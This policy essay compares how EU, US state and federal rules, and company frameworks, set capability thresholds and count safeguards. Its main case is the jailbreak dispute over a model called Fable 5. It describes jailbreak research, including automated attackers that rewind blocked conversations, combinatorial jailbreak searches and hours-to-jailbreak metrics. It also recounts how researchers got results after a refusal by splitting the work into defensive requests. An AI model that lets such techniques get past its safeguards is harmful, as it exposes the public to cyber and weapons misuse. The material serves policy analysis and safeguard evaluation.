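Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define tiers, which are in effect its capability thresholds. The consequences of a high score depend on these tiers. They must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, although companies may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company always has a next threshold to watch for.

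Because the tiers are based on capability, adding a filter should not move a model into a lower tier. OpenAI adopted the same principle in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The option to include risk estimates weakens the principle somewhat, since a company could count its safeguards when estimating the risk.

Reaching a tier doesn't by itself stop a release. The company must have described in advance which safeguards it would need at that tier, and must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it decides the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections, reassess the risk and, as necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

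Safeguards count at this second step, and the Code requires companies to test them too. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly testers must examine it, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove it by fine-tuning. A company that relies on filters to release a very capable model must therefore test them more thoroughly than a company whose model has little dangerous ability.

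In the invented example, the model's score of 58% places it in the tier and triggers the planned safeguards. Testers then attack the guarded product, and the best jailbreak they find raises its score from 2% to 30%. The company must decide whether it can accept the risk of a product that attackers can push to 30%. Both numbers are needed, because the 58% measures the capability the filters are holding back and the 30% measures how well they hold it back under attack.

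Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that testers failed to elicit its full capabilities, or that attackers bypass or disable the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin beyond "appropriate", so two companies with identical results could reach opposite decisions and both comply. The difficulty of choosing a size also led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer in 2024.

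Before releasing a model, each signatory must send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the safety margin it used. Measure 7.3 requires the company to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The company must also explain how it elicited the model in each relevant test and how the scores compare across versions and settings, and it must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These samples can reveal problems that a score doesn't show, such as a model that refused half the tasks or an agent that kept running out of time.

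This report would include much of the information missing from companies' published test results. The AI Office could see, for example, which of OpenAI's tests used custom training and which used only prompts. The public has no comparable right to the full report.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

No one had powers to enforce the Code during its first year. On August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

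The EU AI Office will normally start with technical compliance dialogues. The Commission calls these a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says it will, if anything, hold more of them. Formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence that runs from requests for documents, through direct evaluation, to orders to change, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

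Article 92 of the Act lets the Office test a model to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of *Article 92*. The article doesn't specify which elicitation state to test.

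The European Commission filled much of that gap in July with detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may now request a model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A content filter that blocked the questions in a weapons test would presumably be such a constraint. With the weights, the Commission's testers could scaffold or fine-tune the model themselves, so they would not have to accept the state the developer chose for testing.

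The same rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must see an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. A high score would not be enough on its own, but it could support such a finding if, for instance, the developer had reported a much lower score after a test that elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

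It is uncertain whether the Office can use these powers well. Christoph wrote in May that its unit for these models was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller, and cited a recommendation to increase the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. Good elicitation takes skilled people and months of work. A regulator without them could get the weights and still obtain a lower score than the company did.

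### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53 instead requires every large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses third parties and secures its weights. The framework includes the company's own capability thresholds. Kodama and Chen set out standards for model evaluation under the EU Code, but none under SB 53. The developer chooses which version of the model to evaluate, and its framework may or may not explain that choice.

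SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California can penalise a company that promised in its framework to test a helpful-only model with good scaffolding but tested only the product with its safeguards on. The state has little to enforce if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A precise commitment on elicitation creates legal exposure that a loose one mostly avoids, so the most careful developers could face the most legal risk. The fines are probably too small to matter much financially. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the European maximum would be at least 3%. But company lawyers tend to remove sentences that someone could quote against their client, whatever the size of the fine.

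Whether a promise binds a developer can also depend on which document it appears in. Anthropic's former elicitation clause was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, while its framework for California is a separate document. But OpenAI's compliance document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. That may make it easier to argue that OpenAI has bound itself to the framework's elicitation standard, although no court has decided the point.

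Two other provisions of SB 53 cover model versions with fewer safeguards. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Employees may work with models that lack the public product's filters, so an assessment limited to the product would miss part of the risk. Developers must also avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule by presenting a score obtained with safeguards on as the most its model could do, regardless of what testing it committed to in its framework.

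A developer's duty to report an incident can depend on test conditions. A developer normally has 15 days to report that a model deceptively subverted its controls. According to Kodama and Chen, the same behaviour doesn't count as an incident if it appears in a test designed to draw out deception. Without that exception, developers would have a reason to avoid such tests.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best argument for California's approach. AI changes so quickly that legislators who write detailed rules early may lock in bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, a statutory list of elicitation techniques would soon be out of date. The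 argument is fairly persuasive about techniques, but it doesn't explain why the law couldn't require developers to report which state of the model produced each score. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as an open question in implementing the law, and this reporting requirement would fit naturally there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, but Kodama and Chen find it otherwise quite similar. The Carnegie report also counts Illinois among the states that have followed California's model. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to test records could check whether a developer had tested the version of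 its model described in its framework, but only if the framework specified one.

### The federal benchmark

The US federal government has come closer than the states to setting a capability threshold, but only for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process whose results determine whether an AI system is a "covered frontier model". The order did not define that term and gave agencies until August 1 to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency leads the work with the White House's cyber and science advisers, the Department of Defense and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA.

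Little information about the tested version is public. The order covers cyber capabilities and access before release, but this does not establish whether testers turn off the filters, use a helpful-only model or add their own attack tools. A pre-release model may also differ from the released product, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The order's timetable puts the government's 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave partners of this kind Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than the public Fable. If other companies do the same, the version that officials examine could be closer to full capability than the one most people will use. This is an inference from the timetable, and the order does not require it.

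Secrecy is useful because published tasks could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models on them, which would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how well the government elicits a model's capabilities. A company told that its model is covered can't easily work out whether the same model with better filters would have stayed below the threshold.

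A high result has mild formal consequences. The Congressional Research Service describes a voluntary process without licensing or mandatory clearance. The Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Participating companies may work more closely with security agencies and face more probing questions about their training data and the results of attacks on their safeguards.

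The government has gone further than the order. Later in June it issued a separate directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a proposed system of approval before release as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers therefore face more federal pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests, but there is no public rule on which version of their model has to pass.

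Earlier federal testing arrangements had a similar limitation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company. Access after release lets evaluators test the finished product with its safeguards, while earlier access could reveal capabilities that the safeguards hide. However, the timing of access alone doesn't guarantee either kind of test.

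### Proposals before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Whoever designs those evaluations would strongly influence which models reach the market, since the same model might fail when tested as a helpful-only agent but pass easily when tested as a product with safeguards.

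The choice of which version to test would matter most under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The regulator would need to assess both raw capability and safeguards. Testing only for raw capability could lead it to refuse nearly every frontier model, however well guarded, while testing only the product could lead it to license a model whose dangerous abilities a single jailbreak could unlock.

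The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch how staff elicit a model's capabilities and might notice if the official tests used weaker methods than the company's engineers use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act has already changed considerably. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to satisfy both a federal evaluator who tests one version of a model and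 a state that enforces promises about another.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants states to remain free to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Amodei argues that whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, a passage that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. A developer that passed the required test could then still have to defend its choice of test in court.

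Anthropic's June framework is more specific about which version should trigger government action. Under one of its options for policymakers, an agency could intervene if the developer's or an independent evaluator's assessment found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. To guard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to rely on those assessments rather than its own view of the risk.

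Capability would still matter under this proposal, because developers would have to test their models for each major risk and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to publish a new test report if they released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater ability. To take a model off the market, however, the agency would need evidence that the deployed product was dangerous, and a high capability score alone would not be enough. The phrase "as deployed" leaves open how hard an evaluator may attack the product before judging it.

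## The case for judging the model with its safeguards on

Anthropic proposes judging models "as deployed" because most people who want to misuse a hosted model have to go through the product. The harm they can do therefore depends on what they can obtain despite its filters, trained refusals and account checks. Testing the model without these safeguards measures a version that almost none of them can reach.

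Blocking Fable 5 over its score without safeguards would also have denied customers its ordinary uses because of requests that the product does not answer. Early data from Anthropic showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

Supporters also argue that counting safeguards gives developers a reason to invest in them. If two developers have equally capable models and only one spends heavily on filters, a rule based only on unguarded models treats them alike, so the spending brings no regulatory benefit. Fable's release illustrates this incentive. Anthropic restricted its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before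 the June launch. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the guardrails.

This argument is effective against a rule that blocks or recalls models based on raw capability alone, but much less so against a two-step rule like the EU Code's, under which safeguards count in the release decision.

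A trigger based on models without their safeguards would also catch nearly every leading model, so a regulator would learn little from it. By early 2026, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark had already reached the capability levels their developers classify as high, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Critics can answer that all these models may warrant extra duties. That argument is persuasive if the trigger requires notification or stronger security, but much less so if it requires withdrawal, because the rule would then take most of the market offline.

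### Refusals inside the thresholds

xAI once wrote this view into its rules as a number. Under the framework that xAI (2025) issued in December, it could deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set of biology and chemistry queries. The company also ran tests of ability, including one on practical virology, but set no threshold on them. As written, the rule would pass a brilliant model that refused 96% of the questions and fail a poor one that answered a tenth of them badly.

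xAI's August 2025 version had the same limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of that version, objected that the company had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Whether jailbreaks are included makes a large difference. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a user would succeed about half the time within 14 tries (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A filter that reacts to the topic rather than the wording would do better, but the answer rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind of filter a model has.

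The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 no longer includes the 1-in-20 limit (xAI, 2026). xAI now decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, considering the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The framework mentions risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them. Safeguards still count, but outsiders no longer have a specific number to ask xAI for.

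Refusals can affect a model's rating on Microsoft's scale too, though less obviously. A model can qualify for the lowest level for mass-casualty weapons by not responding to queries about them. The extracts METR collected show that it can also qualify by responding only with public information, which is a test of marginal capability gain. The higher levels all describe help the model gives, starting with some assistance to a PhD-level expert on a known threat. Read literally, the scale could rate the same weights Low with a filter and High without one.

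Microsoft probably doesn't intend that result. It uses the scale to determine whether a model has a capability, and a model that still offers nothing after fine-tuning or careful prompting is more likely to lack it. But the framework doesn't explicitly require testers to remove refusals first, so a model's rating depends heavily on how they interpret the framework.

Meta's testers assess whether a model's risk will stay within the company's thresholds given how Meta plans to release it. They could therefore judge a model differently if it ran on Meta's own servers than if it were offered for download. Meta also counts what a model would "uniquely enable", and it promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

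Muse Spark's two ratings show the advantage of this approach over xAI's old limit. A regulator could use the rating with mitigations for a hosted product and the rating without them for a downloadable model, and could compare the two to see how much of the safety came from the safeguards.

### What Fable 5's safeguards changed

The cyber chapter of the June system card does not include the figures given in some reports, which say that Fable 5's safeguards cut the success rate of exploits from about 80% to about 1%. Anthropic ran the chapter's capability tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off and, as with version 5.1, gave no scores for Fable. The closest comparison is therefore between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

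| Test | What the figure counts | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials ending in a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model gained at least some power to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced on one try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

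In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, about ten times the rate of Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so neither rate predicts success against a fully protected browser. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, the gap between the two models is under 6 points. The effect of Fable's safeguards thus depends on both the filter and the model behind it. Supporters of as-deployed testing conclude from each of the four rows that a Fable user whose cyber requests trigger the filters gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered.

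For a chart in its launch post, Anthropic also ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on the cyber tests in this mode, according to the chart's caption in an archived copy of the post. The same weights can therefore score 88.4%, about 8.8% or zero on the Firefox test, and the last two scores are both for the model with its safeguards on.

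The zero comes from runs in which nobody tried to evade the filters. A separate ExploitBench result gives some idea of how well the filters work on long tasks. They flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. That is excellent coverage, although the model could do part of the work before the filters flagged it.

Anthropic tested how well safeguards resist evasion with an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short offensive task, and it could rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

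This result is better evidence for judging the model as deployed than the zero result, because the attacker was trying. But the tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. The 5.4% here and the 88.4% from Firefox come from different tests, so they are not a before-and-after measurement.

### Inability or refusal

A model may score low with its safeguards on because it can't do the task or because the safeguards stopped it, and the two cases need different precautions. A model that can't write exploits needs no filter against exploit requests, and a thief who took its weights would gain little. If only the safeguards stop the model from writing exploits, the developer has to maintain those safeguards, watch for people bypassing them and guard the weights closely.

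For its attack test, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked skill. Drawing that inference requires knowing what the models can do without safeguards. Anthropic also calls the results without safeguards the most relevant to its own risk assessment, which complicates any argument that cites Fable as a reason to test only the product.

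Developers can also lower a safeguards-on score by blocking a whole subject. At launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that the filters were broader than it wanted. An as-deployed test counts the full reduction in capability from such a block but doesn't measure how much it hinders biologists and students. The test may also measure safeguards that the company already plans to change.

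### Safeguards that change after the test

Fable's safeguards changed several times in its first three months. Anthropic added a stricter cyber filter before restoring access on July 1. In August it relaxed the biology filters, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The September version, Fable 5.1, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

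These changes show how quickly a score measured with safeguards on can go out of date, even when the developer doesn't change the weights. They don't show that dangerous help became easier to get. Many of the biology requests that Anthropic stopped filtering were everyday questions about health or education, and Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5.

The choice of fallback model could also change the score. Fable 5.1 still sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic now has a stronger model, Opus 5. Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials. If Anthropic made it the fallback, Fable's as-deployed score could rise well above 8.8% with the same weights and filters. Opus 5 has its own cyber filters, so the increase might be much smaller than the raw figures suggest, but a regulator would have to test the new combination to find out.

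A safeguard can also fail without anyone changing it. Anthropic had judged the model too risky for general release without safeguards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reasoned that easily broken safeguards would leave the public with much the same risk as having none. The question behind the June order was how easily Fable's safeguards broke. Filters also offer no protection once a model's weights are stolen or published.

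Defenders of the as-deployed view have answers for hosted models, none of which requires a perfect filter. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It stores all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread across many requests. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

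Developers can patch safeguards quickly. Within about two weeks of the June order, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Sally Vincent, a threat researcher at the security company Exabeam, argues in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* (2026) that claims of jailbreak resistance apply only to a single moment, and that the speed of fixing new bypasses is the better long-term measure. Fast patching helps most when an attacker has to use a technique many times, as in a broad hacking campaign, and less when one private success gives someone the missing step for a weapon.

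Identity checks let developers keep strong filters for the public and lift them for people with a legitimate need. Anthropic says it expects its cyber filters to block high-risk professional work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), until it can better limit access to "known good actors". When the June order barred foreign nationals, Anthropic cut off everyone because its existing checks couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time.

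Identity checks also increase the number of versions that count as deployed. For example, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable with its biology safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards in place. A regulator couldn't apply the public product's score to that version and would have to judge it separately, taking its users into account.

The best way to deal with changing safeguards is to retest the model when they change, but current commitments only partly provide for this. xAI's June framework allows for a smaller evaluation when the company has reason to believe that its basis for accepting a risk has materially changed. A weakened filter could qualify, but xAI decides whether it does. Anthropic has promised to share with the US government the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. That promise doesn't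 mention filters that the company relaxes to reduce false alarms.

A law that relies on as-deployed scores could tie each score to a specific filter version, fallback model and group of users with access. The score would lapse if the developer changed any of these in a way that let more requests through. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to retest Fable 5 after relaxing its biology filters in August, even if it had not changed the model itself.

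## The case for counting jailbreaks, and the US order against Claude Fable 5

People who would count jailbreaks agree that regulators should judge the product, but they would judge it by what a determined attacker can extract from it. On this view, safeguards matter only to the extent that they stop such an attacker. A filter that blocks every direct request for an exploit but fails against anyone who spends an afternoon trying to get around it does little to protect the public, because few honest users wanted an exploit.

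A model that behaves well under ordinary questioning can still behave badly under attack. The industry consortium MLCommons measures both by giving a system ordinary and openly harmful prompts, then repeating the same prompts disguised with known jailbreak techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the two results as related but separate properties, and recommends reading them alongside a capability score because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

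Attackers stopped by one company's safeguards can also "shop around" for a model that will help, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*. A regulator who knows only how each product responds to users who don't try to jailbreak it can't tell which product attackers would end up using.

In the invented example from earlier, the model scores 2% with its safeguards on and 30% under the best known jailbreak. The second figure depends on how hard people have looked for jailbreaks, and a better attacker might raise it close to the helpful-only version's 45%. A rule that counts jailbreaks therefore has to specify how much effort testers should put into finding them.

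### Measuring whether safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures resistance to jailbreaks in hours of expert work. Its staff have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Every one of those systems would fail a yes-or-no test, so the useful result is how long each one took to jailbreak. For biological misuse, that time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

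According to the institute's Xander Davies, the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, also reported that jailbreaks took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards, so a regulator can't infer a model's resistance from its general capability.

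Timm and colleagues, who work with the research group FAR.AI, measured cost instead. They assembled 67 publicly known or home-made building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

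| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | In 500 expert-guided tries | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros are good results, but many jailbreaks could still exist. If the random tries were representative, finding none in 1,000 is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

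OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much the attacker's method matters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either, yet the UK institute had developed one in six hours that spring. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. FAR.AI had deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are more powerful but often cost more. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK test, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

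Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. This matters for a threshold because a jailbreak that doesn't reduce performance brings the jailbroken model's score up to that of the helpful-only version. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI's cheap tests can therefore identify badly guarded models but can't certify the better-guarded ones.

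A count of jailbreaks is less informative than it looks, because it doesn't show what share of requests each one works on. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives figures from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks. 0DIN found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 at launch. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. Both results can be right, since a jailbreak can work on some requests without coming near the 75% in a high-risk field that would make it universal.

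Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 different harmful requests, and counted each apparent success as a jailbreak only if a majority of three AI judges confirmed it. A single lenient judge would have produced a higher total from the same conversations, so a law that relied on a success rate would need to specify how successes are judged as well as how the attack is run.

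Of these measures, expert hours probably come closest to the obstacle a real attacker faces. But they depend heavily on which experts do the work and how much access they get, and a new attack method can suddenly make an old figure useless. Dollar costs are easier to reproduce but cover only the attacks on the testers' list. A regulator would want both figures, along with the date each was measured.

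### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's June 12 statement.

They had found other ways past the filters. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's model card describes a jailbreak from the UK institute. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum writes that the institute developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer work by agents. This fits with Anthropic's statement if the jailbreak didn't work on enough kinds of request to count as universal. But it means Anthropic launched Fable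 knowing that skilled attackers could get something past the filters, and it said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon researchers had written a report on bypassing Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

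Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

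Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access. The blogger Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it first failed at 9:59 p.m. Washington time (Willison, 2026). The government seems to have intended the full shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

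Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose because they normally govern who may receive a technology. CNAS describes the order as the government's first use of such authorities to restrict an AI model. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As far as outsiders know, it contained no capability threshold, test score or description of the state in which the model had to become safe.

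The government took almost three weeks to lift the order. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new, stricter classifier aimed at the reported behaviour.

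The public record doesn't show what standard the new version met. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the government withdrew a product whose safeguards its own testers rated very highly. Outsiders can't check this because, according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

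### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave its account of the order on June 13. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

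Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Amodei, in three calls with officials, disputed that the finding was a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a denial by a source close to Anthropic that the company had refused to resolve the issue, as well as Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Another official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and gone ahead anyway.

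The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. Semafor reported that suspicion about a China-linked group contributed to the June decision, while an Anthropic spokesperson said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. The order is therefore a poor guide to how the government would treat a similar flaw in another company's model.

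Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. When it repeated the task on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company objected that a finding of this kind should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and said that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

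Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the Amazon paper at the time. Her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then got results through ordinary defensive requests and several manual steps, ending with scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

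Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders ask for such help every day. Anthropic had supplied the paper, but Moussouris told The Atlantic that the company was not paying for this opinion. Moussouris also sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department and helped renegotiate an international export agreement whose loose wording had unintentionally covered defensive security work.

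Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable and Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Most signatories had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about the state of the field than about what Amazon found. Anthropic itself does not go as far as the letter, since it calls Mythos 5 more effective at this work than any other model.

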